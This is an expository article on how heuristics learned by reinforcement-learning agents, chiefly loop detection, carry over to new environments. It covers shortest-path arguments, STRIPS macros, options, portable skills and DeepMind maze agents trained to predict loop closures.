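# How heuristics learned by trained agents, such as detecting loops, carry over to new environments

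## Learned heuristics, transfer, and the rule against walking in circles

A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation and usually helps, but isn't guaranteed to. Programmers have long written heuristics by hand, but a program can also learn them by trial and error. An agent that practises finding its way through mazes, for example, may come to behave as if it followed the rule "on returning to a place, try a different way out". The rule doesn't refer to any particular maze, so it might also work in a new maze or on a website. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents through reward, study whether and when such learned rules carry over to new environments. They have done so in planning programs, simulated houses and puzzle games, and more recently in language models that operate software.

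### Agents, environments and policies

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their 1990s survey *Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning as a step-by-step exchange in which the agent receives some indication of the current state, picks an action, and then receives a numerical reward and the next state. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the map, the objects, the effects of actions and the reward. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting position until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, often with a discount that multiplies each reward by a factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step of delay.

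Their survey has a toy example that contains a loop. The agent is in state 65, takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. Action 1 then gives it a reward of -4 and returns it to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 and lands in state 44. The same action can lead to a different state because the survey allows actions to have random effects. If the effects were deterministic, repeating the same actions would never get the agent out of the loop, as the argument about fixed policies below shows.

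A policy may use only the agent's current observation, or it may also use *memory* of what happened earlier in the episode. Memory usually comes from a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. It matters most when the agent sees only part of its environment, such as the corridor ahead but not the whole maze.

### What can change between training and testing

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment using a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s'|s,a)$, a reward function $R$, and a distribution over starting states. The transition function gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent cannot see everything, an observation function $\phi$ maps the state to what the agent sees. The survey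 also includes a *context*, which stays fixed within an episode and determines which level or task the agent faces. Researchers train the agent on one set of contexts and test it on another.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent sees in training and in testing. *Transfer* is better performance in one environment because of training in another. It is *zero-shot* if the agent gets no further training in the new environment.

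For an agent that finds routes, the map may be new, or larger than any map in training. The walls may have a different colour, which changes only $\phi$. A door may lead somewhere new or open from one side only, which changes $T$. Or the agent may have a new task, such as fetching a key instead of finding an exit, which changes $R$. These kinds of change are not always easy to separate. Kirk and colleagues classify the randomly generated levels of Procgen, a benchmark of sixteen small video games, as variation in state and appearance. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, count the wall positions in the Procgen maze as part of the dynamics. Both classifications are defensible, because a wall can be seen as an object in the world or as a fact about which moves work.

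Researchers test some of these changes much more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state and only 19 vary the dynamics, mostly because rearranging objects in a simulator is easier than building one with adjustable physics. The usual measure of generalisation is the *generalisation gap*, the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts. A small gap doesn't always mean that an agent performs well because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both and has a gap of about zero.

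### The three parts of a routine

A *routine*, as used here, is a reusable piece of learned behaviour or computation. It has a recognition step, which identifies the situation the routine is for, and a response, which is what the agent does next. It also depends on an assumption about the world that makes the response sensible. In the loop rule, the agent recognises that it has already been in the present room during the episode, and responds by leaving through a different door. The assumption is roughly that the earlier choice led back to this room and would do so again.

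An agent's ability to recognise a loop and its ability to respond well can fail separately. If somebody repaints the rooms while the agent is walking, it may not recognise the room it started from, although leaving by another door would still be right. If the "left" command now turns the agent right, it can still recognise the room but will turn the wrong way. If the doors open and close on a timer, the agent may recognise the room and still do worse by switching doors than by trying the same one a minute later.

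Every routine depends on some assumption about its environment. Kirk and colleagues note that one can easily construct collections of environments in which nothing learned in training helps with the test, so anyone hoping for generalisation must assume some shared structure, explicitly or not. Routines differ in how much shared structure they require. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal were invisible in the image. It solved 85% of its training mazes, but on new mazes it did about as well as an agent moving at random. The strategy they had predicted would explain this result. The agent would bump into walls until the pattern of bumps revealed which of the 128 mazes it was in, then replay that maze's solution. This routine consists of a recognition step and a response, and it depends on the maze being one of the 128.

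Training does not necessarily select the routine that transfers best to new environments. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which works every time in the training zoos once the robot has learned to read those maps. Ordinary training on reward selects map-reading because it works better in the training zoos. In a new zoo the robot will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than one in twenty, peeking would have worked better.

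### Why the best route has no loops in it

The loop rule rests on an unusually broad assumption. Suppose the agent sees the full state, every step carries a penalty, and moves are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a route to the goal visits some state twice, the agent could skip everything between the two visits, continue from that state exactly as before, and reach the goal with a smaller total penalty. So no route with the lowest total penalty visits a state twice.

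In *Lecture 12* of an introductory algorithms course at MIT, Demaine, Ku and Solomon prove a slightly more general version in which some steps may have zero weight. A loop can then have zero weight too, so the proof shows only that at least one shortest path has no loop. Such a path through a graph with $|V|$ places has at most $|V|-1$ steps, because it cannot use any place twice. *The Shortest Path Problem*, a set of course notes, gives the example of the path 1-2-3-4-2-5, which has five steps. Cutting out the loop 2-3-4-2 leaves 1-2-5, which has two.

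The argument uses no facts about corridors. It goes through for any collection of states joined by costly, repeatable moves, whatever the states are and however many there are, and so a rule built on it could in principle survive a new map, a bigger map and a new coat of paint. (It is an argument about the best route in hindsight, though. An agent in an unfamiliar maze does not have the graph in front of it, and may have to walk a loop to find out that it is one.)

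### Why a fixed policy cannot get out of one

A second argument concerns the agent's own behaviour. Suppose the policy $\pi$ is fixed and deterministic and sees only the current state, and write $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

If the agent is in the same state at times $i$ and $j$, it takes the same action both times, lands in the same next state, and so on, which gives $s_{j+k} = s_{i+k}$ for every $k$. An agent that revisits a state before reaching the goal will therefore never reach it. If there are $N$ states other than the goal, an agent that has made $N$ moves without reaching the goal has made $N+1$ visits to those states, counting the start, so it must have visited at least one of them twice. The agent therefore either reaches the goal within $N$ moves or never does.

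Suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring in clockwise order, with an exit off C, and the policy always takes the clockwise door. Starting from A, the agent goes A-B-C-D-A, returning to A after four moves, the maximum the argument allows. It walks past the exit on every lap.

Now give the agent a memory of the doors it has left by, and one extra rule: on returning to a room, take an untried door, and if several are untried, prefer an exit to a door that leads back the way it came. The first four moves are the same. Back in A, the agent has already used the clockwise door, so it takes the other one, to D. It has been in D before and left clockwise, so it goes on to C. There it has a choice between the exit and the door to B, the rule prefers the exit, and it leaves on move seven:

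A-B-C-D-A-D-C-exit.

The shortest way out takes three moves, so the rule is far from optimal, but it does fairly well compared with other simple methods. An agent that picks a door at random at every step takes 13 moves on average to get out from A. The preference for exits also helps. If the agent had turned towards B at that point, and had taken the door it had used longest ago whenever it ran out of untried ones, it would have left on move 11.

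The four rooms could instead be web pages. A is the front page of an online shop, B a category list, C a product page and D the help page. The clockwise door is a link marked "next", the other door is a link marked "previous", and the exit is the checkout button. An agent that always clicks "next" cycles through the same four pages forever, while an agent with the extra rule reaches the checkout on the seventh click. The response and the assumption carry over unchanged, but recognition has to adapt because the agent must treat two loads of the same page as the same page even when the advertisement at the top has changed.

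Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, studied how much an agent can achieve with little more than a rule against walking in circles. Their agent remembers which states it has visited since the last reward. When it returns to one of them, it picks an action at random, possibly the same one as before, and stores that action as its policy for the state. Otherwise it follows its existing policy.

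They proved that this works on every task they call reducible. The check for reducibility starts with the states where some action earns the reward at once. It then repeatedly adds every state that has an action whose possible outcomes all lie among the states already collected. The task is reducible if this eventually takes in every state, even if chance decides exactly where each action leads. On such a task the agent always reaches the reward, and after enough trials it stops revisiting states on the way, so no later trial takes more steps than there are states. The proof assumes a fairness condition, that the agent tries an option infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to do so. The proof doesn't limit how long the learning takes. In their simulations, the number of trials grew almost in proportion to length for corridors, and faster for chains of states in which any wrong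 action sends the agent back to the start.

After training, the agent of Ameloot and Van den Bussche has a stored policy, which in the ring might include "in C, take the exit". That entry is useless in any other building, but the procedure that produced it, "on a revisit, choose again", could transfer. A trained network may contain entries like this, the procedure, or both, and its score on the training map is not enough to tell which.

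### Where the rule breaks down

Ameloot and Van den Bussche assume that the agent can identify every state exactly, and they leave limited sensing to future work. Real agents often cannot tell two places apart. Kaelbling (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, gives the example of an agent going from an office to a printer. It may end up in either of two places that both look like "hall" but require different actions. Any deterministic policy without memory takes the same action in both places, which is wrong in one of them, so it takes infinitely many steps on average.

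Memory helps, but a loop detector that relies on appearance will now raise false alarms, though these are not always harmful. If B and D look alike in the ring, the agent mistakes D for B when it gets there on its third move, turns back to C and leaves on move five, two moves sooner than the agent with perfect recognition. An observer who counted only successes would credit it with recognising a loop that it had not walked.

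An agent may also need to retry an action because something has changed out of sight. Suppose the exit off C is locked and a lever in D unlocks it. An agent that tries the exit and then pulls the lever should go back and try the exit again, because the room looks the same but the full state, which includes the lock, is different. A rule that crosses off every door after one attempt would keep the agent inside. Retrying can also make sense when the outcome is random. If a door sticks half the time, one failed push is a poor reason to give up on it, and the agent in state 65 did well enough by repeating itself.

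The cut-out argument works only if loops make a path longer, so Demaine and colleagues have to exclude graphs with loops of negative total weight, where each further lap makes the path "shorter" and no shortest path exists. Designers of training rewards can accidentally create similar loops, in which each lap earns the agent more reward. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a grid world where the agent earns a bonus whenever it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. An agent that paces between two neighbouring cells (forward, two turns, forward, two turns) collects up to 0.118 per lap. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that adds up to about 2.0, whereas an agent that heads for the goal the whole way collects at most 1.

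The standard fix is to give the agent a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a score for how promising a state is. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a theorem that Ng and colleagues published in 1999 and adds that single moves around a loop may still yield a bonus, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Some circling is useful for reasons unrelated to bonuses. For example, a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban paces while it works out a plan.

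Exploration is the most common exception to the rule against revisiting places. An agent that walks into a dead end has to come back through places it has already seen, so a strict ban on revisits would trap it there. Zisselman and colleagues trained agents with memory only to spread their visits over as many different states as possible, and in the Procgen maze these agents learned to visit every reachable cell. With 200 training levels, their score fell by only 1.7% on new mazes, compared with 38.8% for agents trained on the maze's own reward for reaching the goal. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a varied tour is harder to memorise than a route to a goal, so training pushes the explorer towards more general behaviour. The contrast is large, though the two figures measure drops in different scores, and exploring a maze well does not by itself give an agent a route to the goal.

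So the arguments support something closer to "do not repeat the same action in the same situation with the same information". "Never return to a place" is the wrong rule, and "never try the same door twice" is only somewhat better. The condition about information matters even when the agent can see everything, as Ghosh and colleagues showed with a guessing game. The agent is given a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right, losing a point for each wrong answer. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, makes its best guess and, if that is wrong, repeats it at every later step, because its policy depends only on the picture, which has not changed. An agent that works by elimination has the same success in training and does better on new pictures, because it uses the information that its earlier guesses were wrong.

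An agent without memory does best in this game by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of its confidence in each label. If it is 64% sure of "coat" and 36% sure of "shirt", it should say "coat" about 57% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with limited training is always partly uncertain about a new environment, even one it can see completely, and that its own failures are evidence about which environment it is in.

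The amended rule handles the lever, because the agent has learned that the lock has changed, and the dead end, because the agent returns to a junction and takes a different branch. It helps less with sticking doors and not at all with loops that earn reward. "Knowledge" must also mean knowledge relevant to what the action will do. Otherwise, knowing that it had failed nine times rather than eight would count as new knowledge for the agent, and the rule would forbid nothing.

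### Wall-following

Wall-following means keeping one hand on a wall and following it. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, this takes walkers along every corridor until they reach the exit, without a map or any memory of places. Zisselman and colleagues used a hand-written wall follower as their benchmark for near-optimal exploration of the Procgen maze.

Wall following relies on a narrower assumption than the loop rule does. A maze with loops contains blocks of wall that are not connected to the boundary, and an agent that keeps its hand on one of them circles it forever. In the ring of four rooms, if the exit is in the outer wall, an agent that walks clockwise with its left hand on the outer wall leaves through C on the third move, while one that walks clockwise with its right hand on the inner block never leaves. The second agent could escape by marking the spot where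 it started. When it came back to the mark, it would know that its wall was detached from the boundary, and it could apply the loop rule by crossing to another wall.

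## Reusable skills in planning and early reinforcement learning, 1972 to 2015

Programmers built reusable skills by hand for decades before anyone trained a neural network to escape a maze. Whenever they stored a solution, they had to decide which details to keep. The agent needed some details to act on, but a skill that depended on one particular door was useless in a building without that door.

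### Plans with the names taken out

In the early 1970s, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Its planner, STRIPS, represented each action by the facts that must hold beforehand, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions leading from the current facts to the goal. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) added a way to store a solved plan and reuse it as if it were a single action. Such a stored plan is usually called a *macro-operator*, or macro.

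In their running example, the robot goes through door D1 from room R1 into room R2, then pushes BOX1 back through D1 into R1. Stored with these names, the plan is worth keeping only if the robot often has to fetch that box from that room. Fikes and colleagues point out that replacing every name with a variable can make the plan too general or leave it too specific. If the second step were a special push that works only from R2 to R1, the first step would have to end in R2, so that name would have to stay. R1 is both the room where the robot starts and the room where the box ends up, but only by coincidence, and using a single variable for R1 would require the two rooms to be the same.

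So their procedure starts by giving every occurrence of a name in the plan's starting facts its own variable, which splits R1 into several unrelated ones. STRIPS had already proved, for each action, that the action was possible at that point in the plan. The procedure repeats those proofs with the variables in place. Where a proof works only if two variables stand for the same thing, the procedure merges them, and where it needs a particular constant, the constant goes back in. In the example, the proofs require that the room the robot enters is the room that holds the box, and that doors connect the rooms, but they don't require the first and last rooms to be the same. The stored plan becomes "go into an adjacent room and push a box from there into any room adjacent to that one". (Some plans need a further guard. In a plan that pushes two boxes to two places, the planner could pick the same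 box twice and conclude that it would end up in both, so the procedure adds a condition that the boxes differ.)

Fikes and colleagues tested macros on five problems in an environment of seven rooms and eight doors. On the third problem, macros saved only about half a minute out of seven minutes. On the fourth, which involved pushing three boxes together, they cut the total time from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, and the search tree from 51 nodes to 9. The fifth required an eleven-step plan, which STRIPS found in about nine minutes with macros and could not find without them. The conditions were favourable, since all five problems used the same building and Fikes and colleagues had designed the sequence to show macros at work.

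Macros also give the planner more to search. STRIPS can use just the beginning of a stored plan, so a macro of $n$ steps adds $n$ candidates whenever the planner looks for a useful action. Fikes and colleagues deleted any macro that a longer one contained, which left two after the five problems. They still expected the collection to grow too large for the planner eventually unless it could also discard other macros. They suggested discarding those it seldom used, but had not tried this.

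PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans, had something close to a rule for cutting out loops. After each action, it searched the plan backwards from the goal for the latest point from which the remaining steps would work in the current situation. STRIPS occasionally produced plans in which one action was followed by another that exactly undid it. Since the situation was the same after the two actions as before them, PLANEX skipped both. It could also change the robot's route. In one run, the robot was supposed to go through a second room into a third, but found a box blocking the door between them. The plan used variables instead of room names, so PLANEX could apply it to a different set of rooms, and it sent the robot through a fourth room instead.

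### Loop escape as an option

A macro is a sequence of steps, though PLANEX could skip or repeat some of them. In reinforcement learning, a skill is more naturally a policy, which chooses each action based on the current state. Sutton, Precup and Singh proposed a standard form for such skills in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An *option* is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, $\pi$ is the policy it follows while the option runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. For example, an agent might start a door-opening option wherever there is a door, reach for the knob and turn it, and stop when the door is open. A second policy chooses among options as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. A fixed sequence of actions is a special case of an option, so the framework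 also covers macros.

Writing the loop rule as an option takes some care because the rule depends on where the agent has been, as well as where it is now. Sutton and colleagues distinguish Markov options, which depend only on the current state, from semi-Markov options, which may also depend on what has happened since the option started. A semi-Markov option can, for example, stop after running for too long. But neither kind can use events from before the option started, and loop escape starts only after the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier. The state must therefore include a record of where the agent has been.

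Let $M$ be the set of pairs (room, door) that the agent has used so far in the episode, and let the full state be $(s, M)$, where $s$ is the room. Loop escape is then

- $I$: all $(s, M)$ in which the agent has left $s$ by at least one door and at least one other door of $s$ is untried;
- $\pi$: take an untried door of $s$, and an exit if there is one;
- $\beta$: 0 inside $I$ and 1 everywhere else.

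In the ring of four rooms from the previous section, this option becomes available when the agent returns to A after four moves. If selected, the option takes the agent through D and C and out of the exit in three moves. If the agent had reached a new room or one with no untried doors, the option would have stopped, and the higher-level policy would have had to choose something else.

The agent uses the starting set to recognise the situation and the policy to respond. The triple has no separate component for the assumption, although the stopping condition can end the option in some cases where the assumption fails. Sutton and colleagues mention a robot-arm controller that stops if something unexpected takes it outside the situations it was designed for. The loop option above has no such check. If the agent tries a locked exit and then pulls the lever that unlocks it, $M$ still lists the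 exit as used.

The framework also leaves open how to describe the state, which Sutton and colleagues present as an advantage because it doesn't commit them to a particular method of abstraction. But transfer depends heavily on the description. The loop option works in any building where the agent can fill in $M$ correctly, while an option whose policy is a table of rooms and doors works only in the building that table describes.

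### Coordinates or sensors

*Building Portable Options* (Konidaris and Barto, 2007) addressed the problem that agents usually learn an option in the same state space as the task they are solving, so they can't use it in a similar task with a different state space. Suppose an agent learns to reach a lock and stores the skill as a table of moves for each coordinate, such as up in cell (3, 7) and left in cell (3, 8). If the lock is somewhere else in the next room, following the table takes the agent to the wrong place.

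They therefore separated two descriptions of the same situation. The *problem-space* description contains what the agent needs to solve the present task, such as its coordinates and the room number, and can change from one task to the next. The *agent-space* description consists of features that are present in every task and always mean the same thing, typically the readings of the agent's own sensors. An option learned in agent-space might be to go left when there is blue light to the left. It can carry over to a new room because "blue light to the left" still has the same meaning there.

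They tested the idea in a family of grid worlds in which an agent passes through a series of locked rooms. To leave a room, the agent must press a lock and walk through the door, and in some rooms it must pick up a key first. Open doors give off red light, keys green and locks blue. The agent has a sensor for each colour on each of its four sides, and the twelve readings make up the agent-space. The problem-space consists of the room number, the agent's two coordinates, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open.

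Konidaris and Barto generated 100 such worlds at random, each with two to five rooms. Some agents had three agent-space options, for picking up a key, unlocking a door and going through it, which they had to learn from scratch. These agents trained for 100 episodes in each of up to ten worlds, then were tested in another world where they had not practiced the options. In their first world, they did about as well as agents without options. After training in five worlds, they learned a new one about as quickly as agents given perfect options for it.

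Agents with both kinds of option did best. A problem-space description is worth keeping partly because sensor readings don't always determine what to do, as with the two identical-looking halls on the way to Kaelbling's printer. So even the agents whose options were all in agent-space used the problem-space to choose an option, and used the sensors only to carry it out.

This is a clear demonstration of transfer, but Konidaris and Barto supplied much of what made it possible. They chose the sensors, decided which events deserved an option, and made each colour mean the same thing everywhere. If keys gave off blue light and locks green, the agent would still recognise the blue light and walk to it, but it would reach the wrong object because the colours no longer meant what its skill assumed.

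Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features*, generalized the idea into a framework in which tasks are related if they share some features. Their agent carries a shaping function from task to task. This function is a learned score, like the $\Phi$ of the previous section, that rewards the agent for reaching promising states. Experience with a sequence of tasks significantly improved the agent's performance on a later, related task.

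The loop rule fits this scheme only in part. "I have been here before" and "this door is untried" mean the same thing in every building, so they would make good agent-space features. But the agent has to compute them by comparing its present place with places it remembers, since a light sensor cannot detect them. This comparison requires descriptions detailed enough to tell one room from another. So even if the response to a loop transfers fully to a new building, recognizing the loop still depends on the details of that building.

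### A learner with only a loop rule

Ameloot and Van den Bussche avoided the recognition problem by letting the agent identify every state exactly. They wanted to know how little an agent needs in order to learn a route, not to build an efficient learner. The question interested them partly because animals learn to travel between nest and feeding ground.

Their agent follows its stored actions, which it keeps from one trial to the next. It draws a new action at random only when it revisits a state before reaching the reward.

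Suppose this agent starts in the ring with "clockwise" stored for every room. Four moves bring it back to A, where it draws again. If it draws the door to D, then in D the door to C, and in C the exit, it leaves on move seven, by the same path as the agent that prefers untried doors. Because it doesn't remember which doors it has tried, its chance of making those three draws in a row is only one in twelve. On its second trial it goes A-D-C-exit in three moves. It revisits no room, so it doesn't change its policy again.

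The proof that such an agent always reaches the reward on a reducible task works outwards from the goal. If the agent kept returning to a state from which one action earns the reward, it would draw again each time, and by the fairness condition it would eventually draw that action and end the trial. So it can return to such a state only finitely often. The next layer consists of states with an action that always leads to one of those inner states. If the agent returned to one of these outer states forever, it would draw that action infinitely often and so visit some inner state infinitely often, which the first step rules out. The argument continues layer by layer until it covers every state. A second argument, also working outwards, shows that the stored actions eventually stop changing.

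Fairness is necessary for that second part. Ameloot and Van den Bussche give an example with three states, where state 3 holds the reward. From state 1, action $a$ leads to 1 or 3 and action $b$ leads to 2. From state 2, $a$ leads to 1 or 3 and $b$ always leads to 3. Suppose $a$ is stored for both states. On the first trial, the agent tries $a$, lands back in 1, switches to $b$ and goes to 2, where $a$ takes it to the reward. On the next trial, it starts with $b$ and goes to 2, where $a$ takes it back to 1, so it switches to $a$ and reaches the reward directly. These two trials could alternate forever. The agent would reach the reward every time but never settle on a route, because it never visits state 2 twice in one trial and so never replaces the bad action stored there. Fairness rules out outcomes that keep lining up this way forever.

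Another of their examples shows a weakness in the loop rule itself, which revises the choice made where the loop closes, even when the agent went wrong earlier. From state 1, action $b$ leads straight to the reward state, while action $a$ leads to state 2, where every action either keeps the agent in place or moves it to the reward state, depending on chance. An agent that has $a$ stored for state 1 may get stuck in state 2 for a while on every trial. It keeps changing its action there, which makes no difference, and never reconsiders its choice in state 1 because it doesn't return there during a trial. The task is not reducible, because no action in state 2 guarantees progress.

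Ameloot and Van den Bussche wrote the loop rule into the agent, and training didn't produce or improve it. The agent must learn a new route for each task. Their theorem allows any starting policy, so an agent that arrives with stored actions from an old task will still learn a route if the new task is reducible, but those actions may not save time. For future work, they suggest grouping similar states and storing one action per group, which would again require deciding how to describe a state.

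### Can agents find such descriptions for themselves?

By 2015 it was fairly clear that whether a skill can be reused depends largely on how the agent's surroundings are described. A macro works in any building that its programmers describe with the same predicates, and an agent-space option works wherever the agent's sensor readings mean the same thing. People had chosen those descriptions, and it was still unknown whether an agent could learn a suitable one through training alone. This applied both to skills like reaching a lock and to recognising a loop, which researchers began training networks to do in 2016.

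Later research has studied how to discover options automatically. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey, describes methods that train skills across many tasks so that an agent can reuse them to learn further tasks quickly. The designers still specify the range of tasks in advance. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts options from a few source tasks, ideally ones representative of the domain. It always uses a description coarser than the raw state, so that each option might apply to more than one task.

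Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, tested the effect of the description directly. When their agent meets something unusually novel, it works out which parts of the image account for the novelty and creates an option whose goal is to reproduce only those parts. This agent scored higher in all three test environments, including the Atari exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge*, than one that used the same procedure but had to reproduce the whole image. In two of the three, the whole-image agent did worse than an agent that sought novelty without any options.

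In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the median goal detector fired in about 71 different states. One fired whenever the explorer stood in a certain part of the screen, so it carried over between rooms, although standing there may be useful in one room and pointless in the next. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discovered goals are useless, such as those that depend on moving enemies. Their agent also relied on existing image-processing tools, including a pretrained network in the Atari game, to divide images into objects rather than learning to do so itself.

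Lintunen and Machado (2026) left more of the description to training in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns to predict which action it took from what it saw before and after, and this pushes its internal description towards the things it controls. From that description it learns features that change slowly as it plays, and it trains one option to raise each feature's value and another to lower it. This comes close to learning an agent-space. Options built on the learned description did better than those built on the raw image.

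Lintunen and Machado tested transfer using a copy of the agent from 0.4% of the way through training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, when it had seen only the first room. They ran two of its options in other rooms without further learning. One still moved right and down ladders, and the other still moved left along ropes and also used a pole that looked like a rope. Both avoided skulls. Lintunen and Machado call this evidence anecdotal, and they selected the two options themselves, so it shows that such transfer can happen but not how often. They also report that options raised the agent's median score across ten games by a factor of 2.5, but that figure measures the benefit within a game, not transfer to unseen rooms.

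Neither result settles whether loop detection carries over to new environments. Wayfarer can recognise a ladder in a room it has never visited, but it receives only a short stack of recent frames, so it has no record of having left a room a minute earlier. Lintunen and Machado leave longer memory to future work.

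## Maze agents trained to recognise loops, 2016 to 2018

In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) at the AI company DeepMind put agents in 3D mazes and rewarded them for finding a goal. They also trained some of the agents to recognise loops by having them predict, at every step, whether they had returned to a place they had visited earlier, and telling them whenever they had.

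The agent sees the maze in the first person, as a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 or 2 for each piece of fruit along the way. Each time it reaches the goal, the simulator moves it to a new starting place in the same maze. It then has to find the goal again, as often as it can before time runs out. A good strategy is to explore until it finds the goal, remember the location, and go straight back each time.

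The experiments used five mazes. The goal stayed in one place in a small maze and a large one, and changed position every episode in another small maze and another large one. The fifth maze was shaped like a letter I, with the goal hidden in one of its four arms. Each maze's walls stayed the same throughout training and testing, so no agent faced a layout it had not trained on.

### How the loop label works

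The idea comes from robotics, where a robot often has to build a map while working out its own position on it, a problem called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). When the robot recognises a place it has already mapped, known as a *loop closure*, it can correct the errors it has built up since it was last there.

For the maze agents, the training program tracked the agent's position $p_t$ by adding up its velocity over time. The label $l_t$ is 1 if there are two earlier moments $t' < t'' < t$ such that

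$$\|p_t - p_{t'}\| \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \|p_t - p_{t''}\| \ge 2,$$

with distances measured in maze squares, and 0 otherwise. In words, the agent is near a place where it has been before, and it has been somewhere farther away in between. Without the second condition, nearly every step would count as a loop, because the agent is always near where it was a moment ago. An agent that walks three squares up a corridor and back gets a label of 1 when it reaches its starting point. The label makes no distinction between a wasteful lap around a block of wall and a necessary retreat from a dead end.

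The network processes the image and passes the result through two recurrent layers. From the top layer it computes the policy, an estimate of future reward, and a probability $\hat{l}_t$ that the agent has closed a loop. The loss for the loop prediction is the usual one for yes-or-no questions:

$$\mathcal{L}_l = -\,l_t \log \hat{l}_t - (1-l_t)\log(1-\hat{l}_t).$$

Each training update adds the gradient of this loss, multiplied by a weight between 1 and 10, to the gradient from reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't receive the loop prediction as an input, so the extra loss can change the agent's behaviour only through the layers that both outputs share. If the recurrent layers have to keep track of past positions to predict loops, the policy may come to use that information too. The agent still has to learn from the reward how to respond to a loop, because the labels only train it to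 recognise one.

Some agents also had to predict depth, the distance to the surfaces in the image, on a coarse grid of 4 by 16 pixels.

### What the loop labels added

Mirowski and colleagues tested loop prediction over 100 episodes of 2,250 steps each, in the large maze with a moving goal. The agent had an F1 score of 0.83, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted loops that are real) and recall (the share of real loops that the agent predicts). In a sample trajectory, the false alarms occurred a few squares from a real loop closure.

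The score is hard to interpret without knowing how common loops are. A detector that output "loop" at every step would also get 0.83 if 71% of the steps were loop closures, and an agent that spends thousands of steps in a maze of 135 squares will revisit places often. The familiar layout also helps, since the agent can learn during training what each corridor looks like and where it leads.

Agents that made extra predictions learned much faster. The comparison uses the area under the learning curve, averaged over the best five of 64 training runs, so it reflects both learning speed and final score.

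| Maze | No extra predictions | Depth | Depth and loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-shaped | 143.3 | 197.2 | 199.9 |
| Small, fixed goal | 60.1 | 100.3 | 102.3 |
| Large, fixed goal | 59.9 | 151.6 | 156.1 |
| Small, moving goal | 45.5 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| Large, moving goal | 37.0 | 75.1 | 78.5 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from predicting depth. Adding loop prediction helps in all five mazes, but only by 1% to 5%. The agents in this table that predict depth do so from both the image layers and the recurrent layers. An agent that predicted depth from the recurrent layers alone, and did not predict loops, beat every agent in the table. Loop labels might still help an agent that has no depth signal.

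Recognising loops also didn't get the agent back to the goal any sooner. In the large maze where Mirowski and colleagues measured the F1 score, the best agent with loop prediction took 17.9 seconds to find the goal for the first time and 18.4 seconds, on average, to find it again. The other agents there did no better at returning, which they attributed to the size of the maze. In the small maze with a moving goal, the best agent that predicted only depth cut its time from 14.0 seconds to 7.1, and the one that made every extra prediction cut its time from 11.5 to 7.2.

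Leaving loops promptly should mainly save an agent time on its first search, before it knows where the goal is, rather than on later returns to it. The reported first-search times come from single agents that differ in several ways, so they can't show whether loop prediction helped. The direct test would be to compare what the agent does just after it recognises a loop with what it does when it misses one.

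### Doing well without memory

Mirowski and colleagues also trained an agent with no memory, which chose each action from the current image. In both mazes with a fixed goal, it reached the goal at least once in each of 100 test episodes. It averaged 79 points in the small maze and 81 in the large one, compared with 98 and 153 for a simple recurrent agent. The researchers suggest it might have stored suitable reactions to particular views in its image-processing layers, or learned to follow walls.

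Wall-following could carry over to a new maze, but memorised reactions to particular views would be of little use there. Some evidence suggests memorisation. Mirowski and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity, to identify which of the small maze's 50 squares the agent was in. The probe was right 64% of the time for the agent without memory, so that agent's network at least represented a good deal about this particular maze. But a wall-follower's network could also represent this information without using it, so the probe doesn't settle whether the agent had memorised reactions or learned to follow walls.

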